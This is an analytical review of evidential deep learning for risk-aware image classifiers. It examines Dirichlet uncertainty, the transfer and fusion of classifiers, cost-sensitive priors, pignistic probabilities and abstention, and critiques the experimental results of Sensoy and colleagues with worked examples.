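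The 2022 simulations by Bengs and colleagues illustrate this repair, apparently by accident. They computed the best second-order distribution for up to 100,000 coin tosses and measured its entropy on a scale where a flat distribution scores about 10 and a point mass scores 0. The entropy depended almost entirely on the ratio $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of tosses. For a fair coin, it was 4.87 with 1,000 tosses and $\lambda = 0.1$, 4.94 with 10,000 tosses and $\lambda = 1$, and 4.87 with 100,000 tosses and $\lambda = 10$. For a fixed $\lambda$ of at least 0.1, the entropy fell as tosses accumulated. A single penalty for the whole dataset would produce exactly this pattern, while a penalty on every toss would have kept the entropy roughly constant.

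The repair is hard to apply to a classifier with inputs, because the relevant number of observations is no longer $N$. With a training set of 50,000 images, setting $\lambda = 1/50{,}000$ would treat each image as having the evidence of the entire set. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would treat each as having one observation, leaving a vacuity of 0.91 with ten classes. The right number lies between these and varies by input, because it depends on how many training examples are informative about that input. PostNet and NatPN are designed to estimate it with a density, but their losses still pull the total concentration toward $K + 1/\lambda$.

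A fully Bayesian network would put its prior on the weights instead. What it learned from one image would then affect its predictions for others, and the posterior would determine how much each example counted, but this would require the extra computation that EDL was meant to avoid. The Bayesian reading of EDL as people normally train it supports a narrower interpretation, in which the output is what a Bayesian would believe after $1/\lambda$ observations with the estimated label frequencies. A designer who can justify that number of observations may combine it coherently with a prior, but has to supply the number from outside. Bengs and colleagues raise the same objection to making $\lambda$ shrink with the sample size.

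## Three proposed principles for a risk-aware classifier

A classifier that makes costly decisions has to fit into a working system as well as estimate its own uncertainty. In their 2024 paper, Sensoy and colleagues propose three properties, which they call desiderata, for risk-aware classifiers in real use:

- The output should be a Dirichlet distribution with an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty.
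- Knowledge should transfer smoothly from existing, pre-trained models.
- It should be possible to combine the predictions of two classifiers that know different classes.

They call these properties necessary but not sufficient. The possible additions they list include adaptability to new data, uncertainty estimates that people can interpret, and robustness to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to cause an error.

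They want the classifier to output a Dirichlet because an agent choosing among several labels should take its own ignorance into account, and they look for the simplest method that allows this. Transfer matters because retraining a large model from scratch often costs too much. Replacing the end of the network with a new part that outputs a Dirichlet keeps the features the network has already learned. Combination matters because the world changes, and an operator could add a small specialized classifier for new categories without changing the old one.

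Sensoy and colleagues also expect combined classifiers to offset each other's mistakes. That benefit is doubtful when the classifiers share no classes, because only one of them can be right about a given image.

### Converting a pre-trained network

To test transfer, Sensoy and colleagues took image networks that others had trained for hundreds of epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained each for ten more epochs on its original training set, with the EDL loss and a very low learning rate.

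They measured confidence with an index based on the entropy of the mean probabilities. This entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For a group of test images, they plotted the share of images with entropy below each value, took the area under the curve and divided it by $\log K$. The area under such a curve equals the top of the range minus the average, so the index is simply

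$$1 - \frac{\text{average entropy}}{\log K}.$$

The index is 1 for complete confidence and 0 for an even split among the classes. A good network should have a high index on its correct answers and a low one on wrong answers and unfamiliar images.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 0.952 | 0.974 | 0.776 | 0.759 |
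| CIFAR-10 | EDL-tuned | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 0.751 | 0.849 | 0.636 | 0.550 |
| CIFAR-100 | EDL-tuned | 0.744 | 0.801 | 0.195 | 0.104 |
| ImageNet | Original | 0.777 | 0.815 | 0.601 | 0.475 |
| ImageNet | EDL-tuned | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.357 | 0.302 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while confidence in wrong answers fell sharply. On CIFAR-10, the average entropy of a wrong answer rose from 22% to 63% of its maximum. Confidence in correct answers also fell on both CIFAR sets, though by much less.

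A wider gap between these averages does not necessarily mean that the network is better at detecting its errors. Suppose a two-class softmax network has logits that differ by 10 on a clear image and by 2 on a doubtful one. The index is 0.999 for the clear image and 0.47 for the doubtful one. Halving every logit lowers these values to 0.94 and 0.16. The gap grows from 0.53 to 0.78, although the network ranks the images exactly as before. Some of the improvement in the table could come from softening the probabilities in this way. The index also depends only on the mean probabilities, so it cannot show whether the total concentration is meaningful.

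The only baseline in the transfer test is the original network. A fairer comparison would also train that network for ten more epochs with cross-entropy and apply temperature scaling. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) has a stronger design because it compares 18 methods on ImageNet, including plain cross-entropy, and gives each the same pre-trained network, 50 epochs of training and a search for good settings.

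Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022) ran some of the missing controls on a related method in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*. They froze a trained network and attached a small second network, which takes features from several of the first network's layers and outputs a Dirichlet distribution. The scores below measure how well each version detected unfamiliar images in the CIFAR-10 experiments, averaged over five sources of such images. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

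| Version | Uncertainty score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | Entropy | 87.9 |
| Last layer retrained with cross-entropy | Entropy | 91.6 |
| Dirichlet from the last layer only | Mutual information | 90.2 |
| Several layers, cross-entropy | Entropy | 92.3 |
| Several layers, Dirichlet | Mutual information | 98.4 |

Retraining the last layer with an ordinary loss helped, and a Dirichlet from the last layer alone did no better. The large gain required both a Dirichlet and features from earlier layers. The method did little to help recognize errors on familiar images. Using the top class's probability, it scored 92.2 on CIFAR-10, against 92.1 for the original network, and 85.8 on CIFAR-100, against 86.8.

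These results also weaken Sensoy and colleagues' claim that they knew of no work showing that the related methods they reviewed could meet the transfer requirement. Shen, Bu and colleagues had met it two years earlier in a harder setting, by adapting an ImageNet network to CIFAR-10. The EDL test reused each network's original images and classes, so it showed conversion but not transfer to a new task. Shen, Bu and colleagues also compared a Dirichlet output with a cross-entropy one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 86.6% and 86.3%, but the best detection score for pictures of clothing was 92.0 with the Dirichlet output and 85.0 with the cross-entropy one.

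How well the transfer works depends on the settings. Hofman and colleagues used a KL weight of 1 for EDL on CIFAR-10 but 0.01 on ImageNet. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and tuned six versions of EDL on each of four image sets. On CIFAR-100, the version with an exponential activation did worst, with 18.2% of its wrong predictions above 0.8 confidence, compared with 5.3% for the best version. On a small set of skin images, the exponential version had the lowest share of such errors. No version was best on all four sets, so anyone converting a network should expect to compare several on validation data.

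### Joining classifiers with different classes

Sensoy and colleagues fuse two evidential classifiers by concatenating their concentration parameters. Suppose classifier A is trained on cats, dogs and horses, and classifier B on cars and trucks. For a picture of a cat, A outputs (18, 3, 1) and B, which finds almost no evidence, outputs (1, 2). The fused Dirichlet is (18, 3, 1, 1, 2). Its parameters sum to 25, so the mean probability of "cat" is 18/25, or 0.72.

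This preserves what each classifier concluded about its own classes. If we keep only the animals and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, their distribution is again the Dirichlet (18, 3, 1). The new information is the split between the groups. With $\alpha_0^A$ and $\alpha_0^B$ for the two totals, the mean probability of a class $k$ that belongs to A is

$$m_k = \underbrace{\frac{\alpha_0^A}{\alpha_0^A + \alpha_0^B}}_{\text{one of A's classes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0^A}}_{\text{class } k \text{ within A}}.$$

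In the example, this is 0.88 × 0.82. A's training supports the 0.82, because A learned to tell cats from dogs and horses. The 0.88 comes from comparing the total evidence of two networks that never trained on each other's images, and the mathematics of the Dirichlet does not make that comparison valid.

If B mistakes the cat's outline for a truck and finds 40 units of evidence for "truck", the fused Dirichlet becomes (18, 3, 1, 1, 41). "Truck" then has a probability of 0.64 and "cat" 0.28, although A still correctly answers "cat". Fusion therefore works only if each classifier finds little evidence in images of the other's classes. Pandey and colleagues say people expect evidential models to show high vacuity on unseen inputs, but the standard EDL loss does not train for it.

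Fusion also changes the scale of the uncertainty. Suppose a ten-class network has 50 units of evidence, all for one class. Its vacuity is 0.17 and its top probability is 0.85. Fusing it with a 100-class network that outputs no evidence adds 100 to the total concentration, because each new class has a prior count of one. The predicted label stays the same, but the vacuity rises to 0.69 and the top probability falls to 0.32. Any rule based on these numbers would need adjusting after each fusion.

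Sensoy and colleagues tested fusion by joining their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into a classifier with 110 classes. The original networks reached 62.4% accuracy on the combined test images, and the EDL-tuned networks reached 73.5%. The fused classifier can be right only when the network trained on the image's class is right. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the best possible accuracy is the average of the two networks' separate accuracies, which was about 85% for either pair. Confusion between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes therefore lowered accuracy by about 23 points for the original networks and about 11 for the tuned ones.

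This gain does not depend on a Dirichlet at prediction time. Evidence rises with the logit, so joining the tuned networks' raw logits would have given the same labels, except for ties at the cap. EDL training probably helped by putting the two networks' logits on a comparable scale, because its loss, unlike the softmax loss, constrains their overall level.

The paper also reports how well entropy separated the fused classifiers' errors from their correct answers. The score was 0.782 for the tuned networks and 0.323 for the original ones, where 0.5 is chance. The lower score is puzzling because it would mean that the original networks' wrong answers usually had lower entropy than their correct ones, yet the confidence index was lower for the wrong answers (0.679 against 0.747). Both could be true if the entropies were very unevenly distributed, but the size of the improvement is hard to trust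 without an explanation.

In *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) analyzed the same problem for classifiers that learn groups of classes one after another. The probability of the correct class is the probability of its group times its probability within the group, so the cross-entropy loss is the sum of the loss for choosing the group and the loss for choosing the class within it. They proved that a small loss on choosing the group guarantees a small loss on each classifier's detection of other groups' inputs as unfamiliar, and vice versa.

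Their experiments did not use Dirichlet distributions. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes and replaced a weak method of detecting unfamiliar inputs with a stronger one. The detection score rose from 77.8 to 84.5, and accuracy over all 100 classes rose from 41.2% to 63.3%. Part of the accuracy gain came from better recognition within each group, since accuracy when the group was known also rose, from 84% to 92%.

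Kim and colleagues also noticed that separately trained outputs can be on different scales, which causes errors. They fitted a multiplier and a shift for each group, using a small store of examples from earlier groups. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.2% with ten groups and from 54.6% to 58.0% with twenty. Sensoy and colleagues tried temperature scaling before fusing their original networks and saw no improvement, but temperature scaling cannot shift the logits. Fitting a multiplier and a shift on images from both datasets would have been a stronger baseline, though it requires some of each classifier's data.

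An input that is unfamiliar to one classifier may be familiar to the other, or it may belong to none of the classes. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes these cases because only the first helps to choose a group. A fused Dirichlet can represent both cases, since an input that belongs to none of the classes should leave both totals near their priors. The 110-class test covered only the first case.

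Classifiers that share classes need a different rule. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) uses Dempster's rule to combine evidence from several kinds of sensor when detecting drones. The rule multiplies two sources' beliefs, discards the share that falls on contradictory pairs of labels and rescales the rest. A sensor with high vacuity has little influence, so one sensor can make up for another's weakness. But the rule assumes independent sources and becomes unstable when they conflict strongly. Suppose one sensor assigns a belief of 0.8 to "drone" and another assigns 0.8 to "bird", each with a vacuity of 0.2. Although the sensors disagree, combining them lowers the vacuity to 0.11, with a belief of 0.44 in each label.

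### Whether a risk-aware classifier needs all three

The claim that all three properties are necessary is too strong. A classifier trained from scratch on every class it will ever need could still account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Risk awareness therefore doesn't require transfer or combination, though both are useful because they make such a system easier to build and update.

The argument for a Dirichlet supports a weaker requirement, that the classifier should have some measure of its ignorance, such as disagreement within an ensemble or the width of a credal set. If a later step needs a Dirichlet, it can come from ordinary networks. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 50 networks with cross-entropy, each starting from the same pre-trained model, and chose the Dirichlet parameters to match the mean and variance of the networks' outputs. On the skin images, this Dirichlet's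 top class was correct 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.1% and 75.2% for two evidential networks.

The ensemble satisfies both the Dirichlet and transfer requirements without evidential training. Sensoy and colleagues argue that most alternatives need architectural changes so extensive that the whole network must be retrained. Ensembles don't need such changes, but Sensoy and colleagues also raise a serious objection to the computation required to run many networks for each input.

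Some decisions do not need a second-order output. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, start from the known result that a decision maker who sees only a calibrated forecast maximizes expected utility by acting as if the forecast were correct. Ordinary class probabilities are enough for this, provided they meet a demanding standard of calibration. Among all inputs that receive a particular probability vector, the classes must occur in the proportions given by that vector.

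They then consider a risk-averse decision maker, who wants a level of utility that is guaranteed with, say, 95% probability and is as high as possible on average. They prove that a well-designed prediction set contains all the information this decision maker needs. A prediction set is a list of labels that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier's scores, using labeled data held out from training.

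The best rule is to choose the action whose lowest utility over the labels in the set is highest. Suppose discharging a patient has a utility of 10 if a lump is a cyst and 0 if it is a tumor, while a biopsy has a utility of 7 for a cyst and 6 for a tumor. If the set contains both labels, the rule leads to a biopsy, because its lowest utility is 6 and discharge's is 0. If the set contains only "cyst", the rule leads to discharge. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) extends the approach to decision makers who minimize expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the set's guarantee.

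Second-order uncertainty can still be useful despite these results. The guarantee for prediction sets is an average over inputs from the same source as the held-out data, so it offers little assurance about an unfamiliar scan. A decision maker who can gather more information also benefits from knowing whether it would help, as in the example of the two coins. These are the strongest cases for using a Dirichlet, but both depend on the amount of evidence being meaningful.

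### Costs, abstention and changing data

None of the three principles covers the severity of mistakes, the option of abstaining or changes in the data. An evidential classifier that always returns its most likely label can satisfy all three. If it gives a scan a probability of 0.6 for "harmless" and 0.4 for "cancer", it will return "harmless" however serious a missed cancer would be. Sensoy and colleagues account for severity through separate methods later in the paper. They list adaptability to new data, but not abstention, as a possible extra requirement.

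Other groups focus on these omitted topics. *A Unified Uncertainty-Informed Approach for Risk Management of Deep Learning Models* focuses on distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs. It estimates epistemic uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so it does not need an evidential network.

DAIS, a research program that helped to develop EDL, also emphasizes abstention. Its *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes work for military coalitions, carried out partly by Cardiff University and the US Army Research Laboratory, where two of the 2024 paper's authors work. It calls for a target classifier that alerts decision makers when its recommendations are no longer reliable, for example because conditions have changed since training. It reports that accuracy rises when the system defers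 its most uncertain cases, but the results come only from simulated and academic data.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A Dirichlet over labels can help estimate the probability but does not represent severity. Haimerl and Reich (2025) draw on decision theory to propose risk-based metrics for classifiers in medical devices, and argue that their approach is consistent with current EU regulatory requirements. The EU's AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output and to stop it. An evidential classifier could help them decide when to do so, but so could a prediction set or an ensemble.

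## Building the cost of mistakes into the decision

Each entry $R_{ki}$ of a cost matrix $R$ is the cost of choosing label $i$ when the true class is $k$. For the scan with a probability of 0.6 for "harmless" and 0.4 for "cancer", suppose a missed cancer costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and correct labels cost nothing. The expected cost is then 0.4 × 20 = 8 for "harmless" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "cancer", so "cancer" is the better label even though it is less likely to be right.

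The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out, is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_i \sum_{k} m_k R_{ki},$$

where $m_k$ is the probability of class $k$. With two classes and no cost for correct labels, the rule reduces to a threshold. The positive label is better once its probability exceeds $c_{\text{FP}}/(c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}})$, where $c_{\text{FP}}$ and $c_{\text{FN}}$ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) gives an example with costs of 1 and 2, for which the threshold is 1/3. For the scan it is 1/21, or about 5%.

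Costs can also vary from one input to the next. In an example from Elkan, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses it $20 if it was legitimate. If the probability of fraud is 10%, the expected loss on a $50 payment is $4.10 for approving and $16 for refusing, so the bank should approve. For a $1,000 payment with the same probability of fraud, the expected loss from approving rises to $82 while the loss from refusing stays at $16, so the bank should refuse.

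Adding the same amount to every cost for one true class raises the expected cost of every label equally, so it doesn't change the choice. *Cost Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data* (Khan, Hayat and colleagues, 2015) can therefore set the costs of correct labels to zero. But Elkan warns that the resulting costs may not measure real losses. A widely used set of German credit records assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. The second cost is a missed profit, since a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The matrix still leads to the right decisions, but summing its entries over many customers would misstate the bank's losses.

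For an evidential classifier, the expected cost is an average over the whole Dirichlet distribution. Because the cost is linear in the class probabilities, this average depends only on their means:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \pi_k R_{ki}\Big] = \sum_k m_k R_{ki}.$$

The expected cost of a decision depends on the mean class probabilities, not on the spread of the Dirichlet distribution, so an ordinary softmax classifier can use the same rule of minimizing expected cost. Vacuity matters only because the prior has more influence on the means when evidence is scarce. Sensoy and colleagues build their risk-aware classifiers on this influence.

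### Probabilities for betting

Pignistic probabilities are the probabilities an agent uses to choose an action, derived from its less definite beliefs. The name comes from *pignus*, Latin for a bet. Philippe Smets derived them in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, a 1989 conference paper reissued online in 2013. Smets separates a credal level, where an agent holds beliefs, from a pignistic level, where it acts on them. At the credal level, an agent can believe "cat or dog" without dividing that belief between the two. When it has to bet, it needs ordinary probabilities, because otherwise an opponent could offer it a series of bets on which it would lose money whatever happens.

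Smets's main requirement concerns an agent that faces one of two situations, with a random device choosing between them. Converting its beliefs about each situation into probabilities and then averaging must give the same result as averaging the beliefs first. With a few symmetry conditions, this leaves only one possible conversion, which divides the belief in each set equally among the set's members:

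$$p_k = \sum_{A \ni k} \frac{\mu(A)}{|A|},$$

where $\mu(A)$ is the belief assigned to the set $A$ as a whole and $|A|$ is the number of classes in it.

Standard EDL assigns belief $b_k$ to each class and the vacuity $u$ to the set of all $K$ classes. Smets's pignistic transform then gives $p_k = b_k + u/K$. This is the mean of the Dirichlet, so the class probabilities of an ordinary evidential classifier are already pignistic.

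Equal division makes the result depend on how the designer defines the classes. With no evidence, "vehicle" has a probability of 0.5 if the only labels are "vehicle" and "animal". With the ten CIFAR-10 labels (four vehicles and six animals), the vehicles have a combined probability of 0.4. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) calls the choice of classes a critical and often overlooked design issue.

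Smets applies the costs after this conversion, when computing the expected utility of each action. Sensoy and colleagues include them in the conversion itself, so their pignistic probabilities are already shifted toward labels with less costly mistakes.

### A prior that favors safer labels

The idea first appeared in Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues (2020), in *Not all Mistakes are Equal*, a short paper without experiments. Standard EDL gives every class a prior count of 1. The new method keeps the total at $K$ but divides it unequally, using a second output head on the network:

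$$\boldsymbol{\gamma}(x) = K \,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W} g(x) + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + \gamma_k.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the feature vector that the network feeds into its logits layer, and $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the new head's weights. With three classes, for example, a softmax output of (0.033, 0.3, 0.667) turns the flat prior (1, 1, 1) into roughly (0.1, 0.9, 2).

The class probabilities become $p_k = b_k + u s_k$, where $s_k$ is the softmax share of class $k$. With no evidence, the shares decide the label, but as evidence grows, $u$ shrinks and the label depends more on the evidence. The shares can differ between inputs, because an unclear picture that resembles a truck may need a different safe label from one that resembles a dog.

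### Three ways to train the prior

During training the true class $y$ is known. If the classifier drew its label at random from the pignistic probabilities, its expected cost would be

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_{yi}\,(e_i + \gamma_i).$$

In riskEDL, both heads and the rest of the network learn together. The method adds the following term to the EDL loss:

$$\kappa \sum_{i=1}^{K} R_{yi}\,(e_i + \gamma_i),$$

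with $\kappa = 0.01$ in the 2024 tests. This is the expected cost without its denominator. Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues (2021), in *Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers*, introduced the method and explained the omission. With the denominator, a network could reduce its loss by producing evidence for cheap wrong labels. Suppose class 1 is correct, and labels 2 and 3 would cost 1 and 10. With a flat prior and no evidence, the expected cost is 11/3, or 3.67. Thirty units of evidence for class 2 reduce it to 41/33, or 1.24, although the network still cannot recognize the image. Without the denominator, the same evidence raises the sum from 11 to 41.

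This term can be large compared with the error term in the EDL loss, which never exceeds 2. For a mistake with a cost of 50, each unit of evidence for the wrong label adds 0.5 to the loss. The evidence in riskEDL therefore reflects the costs as well as the data, which makes it harder to interpret as support from the training set.

EDL(p) avoids this by first training an ordinary evidential network and freezing it. It then trains only $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimize the expected cost, including its denominator, which is now fixed for each input. Sensoy and colleagues freeze the network because, when costs are very unequal, it might otherwise learn to choose labels with low misclassification costs even when they are probably wrong.

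The ideal prior for EDL(p) is easy to work out. Let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an input. Averaged over the possible true classes, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\sum_i (e_i + \gamma_i) \Big(\sum_k \eta_k R_{ki}\Big).$$

The inner sum is the expected cost of label $i$, so the loss is lowest when all $K$ prior counts go to the label with the lowest expected cost. A perfect prior head would therefore choose the same label as the standard rule, but that label's prior counts would then be weighed against the evidence for the other labels. The real head is a single layer and will only approximate this.

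EDL(pg) is for an agent that does not know the cost matrix and observes only the cost of the label it chose. It also starts from a frozen evidential network. For each input, it draws a label $i$ with probability $P(i \mid x) = (e_i + \gamma_i)/\alpha_0$, observes the cost $R_{yi}$ and updates the prior head's weights $\Theta = \{\mathbf{W}, \mathbf{b}\}$:

$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \rho\, R_{yi}\, \nabla_\Theta \log P(i \mid x),$$

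where $\rho$ is the learning rate. The update makes a costly label less likely for similar inputs, by an amount that grows with the cost. On average it follows the gradient of the expected cost, because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. This is a policy-gradient method, an adaptation of the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE, and it aims for the same solution as EDL(p) with noisier steps.

EDL(pg) learns only from mistakes, because a correct label has zero cost and so produces no update. In real use, the agent would incur the cost of these mistakes while it learned. EDL(pg) also needs an evidential network already trained on labeled data, so it learns only the prior by trial and error.

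### Tests on digits and photographs

Sensoy and colleagues tested all three methods with LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the MNIST digits, the penalty for overestimating is the square of the difference between the predicted and true digits, while the penalty for underestimating is only the difference. The penalty is therefore 36 for reading a 1 as a 7 and 6 for reading a 7 as a 1. They compare this to a sealed auction, where overvaluing an item can be worse than losing it to another bidder. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty is 1 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, 10 for labeling an animal as a vehicle, and 50 for labeling a vehicle as an animal.

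*Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images* (Galdran, Dolz and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the cost-sensitive baseline. The method adds a multiple of $\sum_i R_{yi}\, p_i$ to an ordinary loss, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of label $i$. Galdran and colleagues designed it for an eye disease with five grades of severity and set the cost of a mistake to the square of the distance between grades. When they minimized the cost term alone, the network assigned every image to one of two common grades, so they kept the ordinary loss. Adding the cost term to cross-entropy raised agreement with the expert grades from 75.8 to 77.3 on a scale up to 100.

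| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST cost | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 9.23 | 72.1% | 11.39 |
| Cost-sensitive training | 99.35% | 7.47 | 72.3% | 4.92 |
| EDL | 99.3% | 7.91 | 72.8% | 10.37 |
| riskEDL | 99.3% | 3.37 | 73.0% | 3.07 |
| EDL(p) | 99.32% | 2.92 | 72.4% | 2.58 |
| EDL(pg) | 99.28% | 3.02 | 73.6% | 2.85 |

These costs must be averages per mistake. EDL misclassified 0.7% of the MNIST images, and no mistake can cost more than 81, so its average cost per image cannot exceed 0.57. An average per mistake can be misleading, since a classifier can lower it by making extra low-cost mistakes, but this is not a serious problem here because accuracy hardly changed. Multiplying by the error rate gives an average cost per CIFAR-10 image of 2.82 for EDL, 1.36 for cost-sensitive training and 0.71 for EDL(p).

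EDL(p) cannot change the evidence, so it can change a label only where the leading class is ahead by less than ten units of evidence. If it used the same evidential network as the EDL baseline, about three quarters of that network's total cost must have come from images with such small leads. This is good evidence that the network's support for its most costly mistakes was usually weak. EDL(pg) overtook cost-sensitive training within a few epochs and ended close to EDL(p), even without access to the full cost matrix.

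The size of the improvement is less certain. Each MNIST figure averages only about 60 to 70 mistakes, so a single 0 misread as a 9 would add more than 1 to it. The baseline also varies between papers. In the 2021 tests, which used the same CIFAR-10 cost matrix and a similar network but a different EDL loss, plain EDL had a cost of 6.1 instead of 10.37. The 2021 version of riskEDL had a cost of 3.54, which is 25% lower than the 4.7 for a cost-sensitive method by Khan and colleagues. In the 2024 tests, riskEDL's cost was 38% lower than that of cost-sensitive training.

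In the 2021 paper, Sensoy and colleagues also checked whether the cost term had damaged the uncertainty estimates. When they used the entropy of the predictions to detect errors on CIFAR-10, EDL scored 0.81 and the risk-aware version scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But these tests used LeNet, a small network that gets more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong. They did not repeat the cost tests on the larger pre-trained networks from their transfer experiments, which were about 95% accurate on the same images.

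### When the evidence outweighs the prior

The prior counts sum to only $K$, so when one class leads the others by $K$ or more units of evidence, the prior cannot change which class ranks first, however costly the mistake. Consider a car that must label the view ahead as "empty road", "plastic bag" or "pedestrian". Missing a pedestrian costs 10 and every other mistake costs 1. The prior head has learned to favor the safest label and outputs prior counts of (0.1, 0.1, 2.8).

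| Evidence | Mean probabilities, flat prior | Mean probabilities, learned prior | Label with learned prior | Expected cost of "empty road" | Expected cost of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.02, 0.63 | Pedestrian | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| (6, 1, 2) | 0.58, 0.17, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.09, 0.40 | Empty road | 2.67 | 0.75 |
| (50, 0, 40) | 0.55, 0.01, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.00, 0.46 | Empty road | 4.42 | 0.56 |

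The expected costs in the last two columns use the flat prior, under which "empty road" is the most likely label in all three cases. The learned prior changes the label in the first case, where "empty road" leads by one unit, but not in the second, where it leads by four. The label with the lowest expected cost is "pedestrian" in all three cases. In the second case, this would hold even if missing a pedestrian cost only 2.5.

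Sensoy and colleagues intend the prior to take precedence only when the model is uncertain, so that a confident classifier still returns the most likely label. This makes sense if plentiful evidence means the label is clear, but in the third case the evidence is both plentiful and conflicting. The vacuity is only 0.03, so the prior has almost no influence, even though there is a 44% chance of a pedestrian. The method handles mistakes caused by a lack of evidence much better than mistakes caused by conflicting evidence.

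The limit also depends on the number of classes, which is unrelated to the costs. With ten classes the prior can overturn a lead of almost 10, and with 1,000 classes a lead of almost 1,000. In the generalized form of EDL described by Liu and colleagues, the prior has an adjustable weight $W$, which would replace the number of classes as the limit. A larger $W$ would let the prior overturn bigger leads, but also override the evidence in more cases where the most likely label was the right choice.

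Choosing the lowest expected cost is unreliable when small probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose all the evidence is for "empty road" and the prior is flat. If missing a pedestrian costs 10, the rule chooses "empty road" once there are more than 9 units of evidence. If it costs 1,000, the threshold rises to 999 units. The amount of evidence an EDL network produces depends heavily on training settings such as the weight of the KL term, so those settings could determine whether the car ever treats a clear road as empty.

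Belief functions offer a more cautious rule, which Denœux reviews. It assumes the worst outcome for any belief that is not committed to a single class. For an EDL output, the cost of label $i$ becomes

$$\sum_k b_k R_{ki} + u \max_k R_{ki}.$$

With a cost of 10 for missing a pedestrian, the car needs more than 27 units of evidence to choose "empty road" under the worst-case rule, compared with 9 under the standard rule. The worst-case rule separates the designer's attitude to ignorance from the costs of mistakes. A less extreme version, the Hurwicz criterion, uses a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes, and the designer chooses the weight to reflect how pessimistic they want to be.

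Neither the 2021 nor the 2024 tests compare the new methods with the standard rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. That comparison would have taken little extra work, because the rule only requires multiplying the existing EDL network's class probabilities by the cost matrix. On CIFAR-10, the rule would label an image as a vehicle once the combined probability of the vehicle classes passed about one sixth. The results therefore show that the learned prior beats plain EDL and one kind of cost-sensitive training, but not that it beats the standard rule.

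### Abstention as an extra action

All three methods always return a label, and the label with the lowest expected cost may depend little on the image. Under the CIFAR-10 cost matrix, if all ten classes are equally likely, any vehicle label has an expected cost of 6.3 and any animal label has one of 20.5. A classifier that minimizes expected cost would therefore label a completely unfamiliar image as a vehicle. Under the MNIST matrix, it would label an unreadable digit as a 2.

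A designer can add abstention to the cost matrix as an extra column for the cost of not answering. Under the standard rule, the classifier then abstains whenever this cost is lower than the expected cost of every label. In the car example, with evidence of (6, 1, 2), the lowest expected cost of any label is 0.75, so the car would abstain if abstaining cost 0.5. When all mistakes cost the same, this rule becomes Chow's rule.

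Adding abstention to the learned prior would be less effective. Abstention is not a class in the training data, so it would have no evidence and would depend entirely on its prior count. If the prior counts still summed to $K$, the classifier could never abstain once any label had $K$ or more units of evidence. In the car example, with $K = 3$, it could not abstain on (6, 1, 2) or on the highly ambiguous (50, 0, 40).

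Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, let the classifier answer with a set of labels, such as {cat, dog}, as a middle option between a single label and no label. Their network converts image features into belief functions, and a final layer computes the expected utility of each possible answer. A set containing the correct label is less useful than that label alone but more useful than a wrong label, so the classifier can return a set when it cannot separate two classes. Like Smets's approach, the network keeps beliefs separate from utilities, though it does not output a Dirichlet distribution.

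### Using costs during or after training

Few later studies seem to have given an evidential network a cost matrix. Research on other classifiers has continued to examine whether to include costs during training or only when making decisions. Elkan recommends training on the unmodified data, then using the estimated probabilities to compute the best decisions. He argues that changing the proportions of the classes in the training set, a common alternative, has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods.

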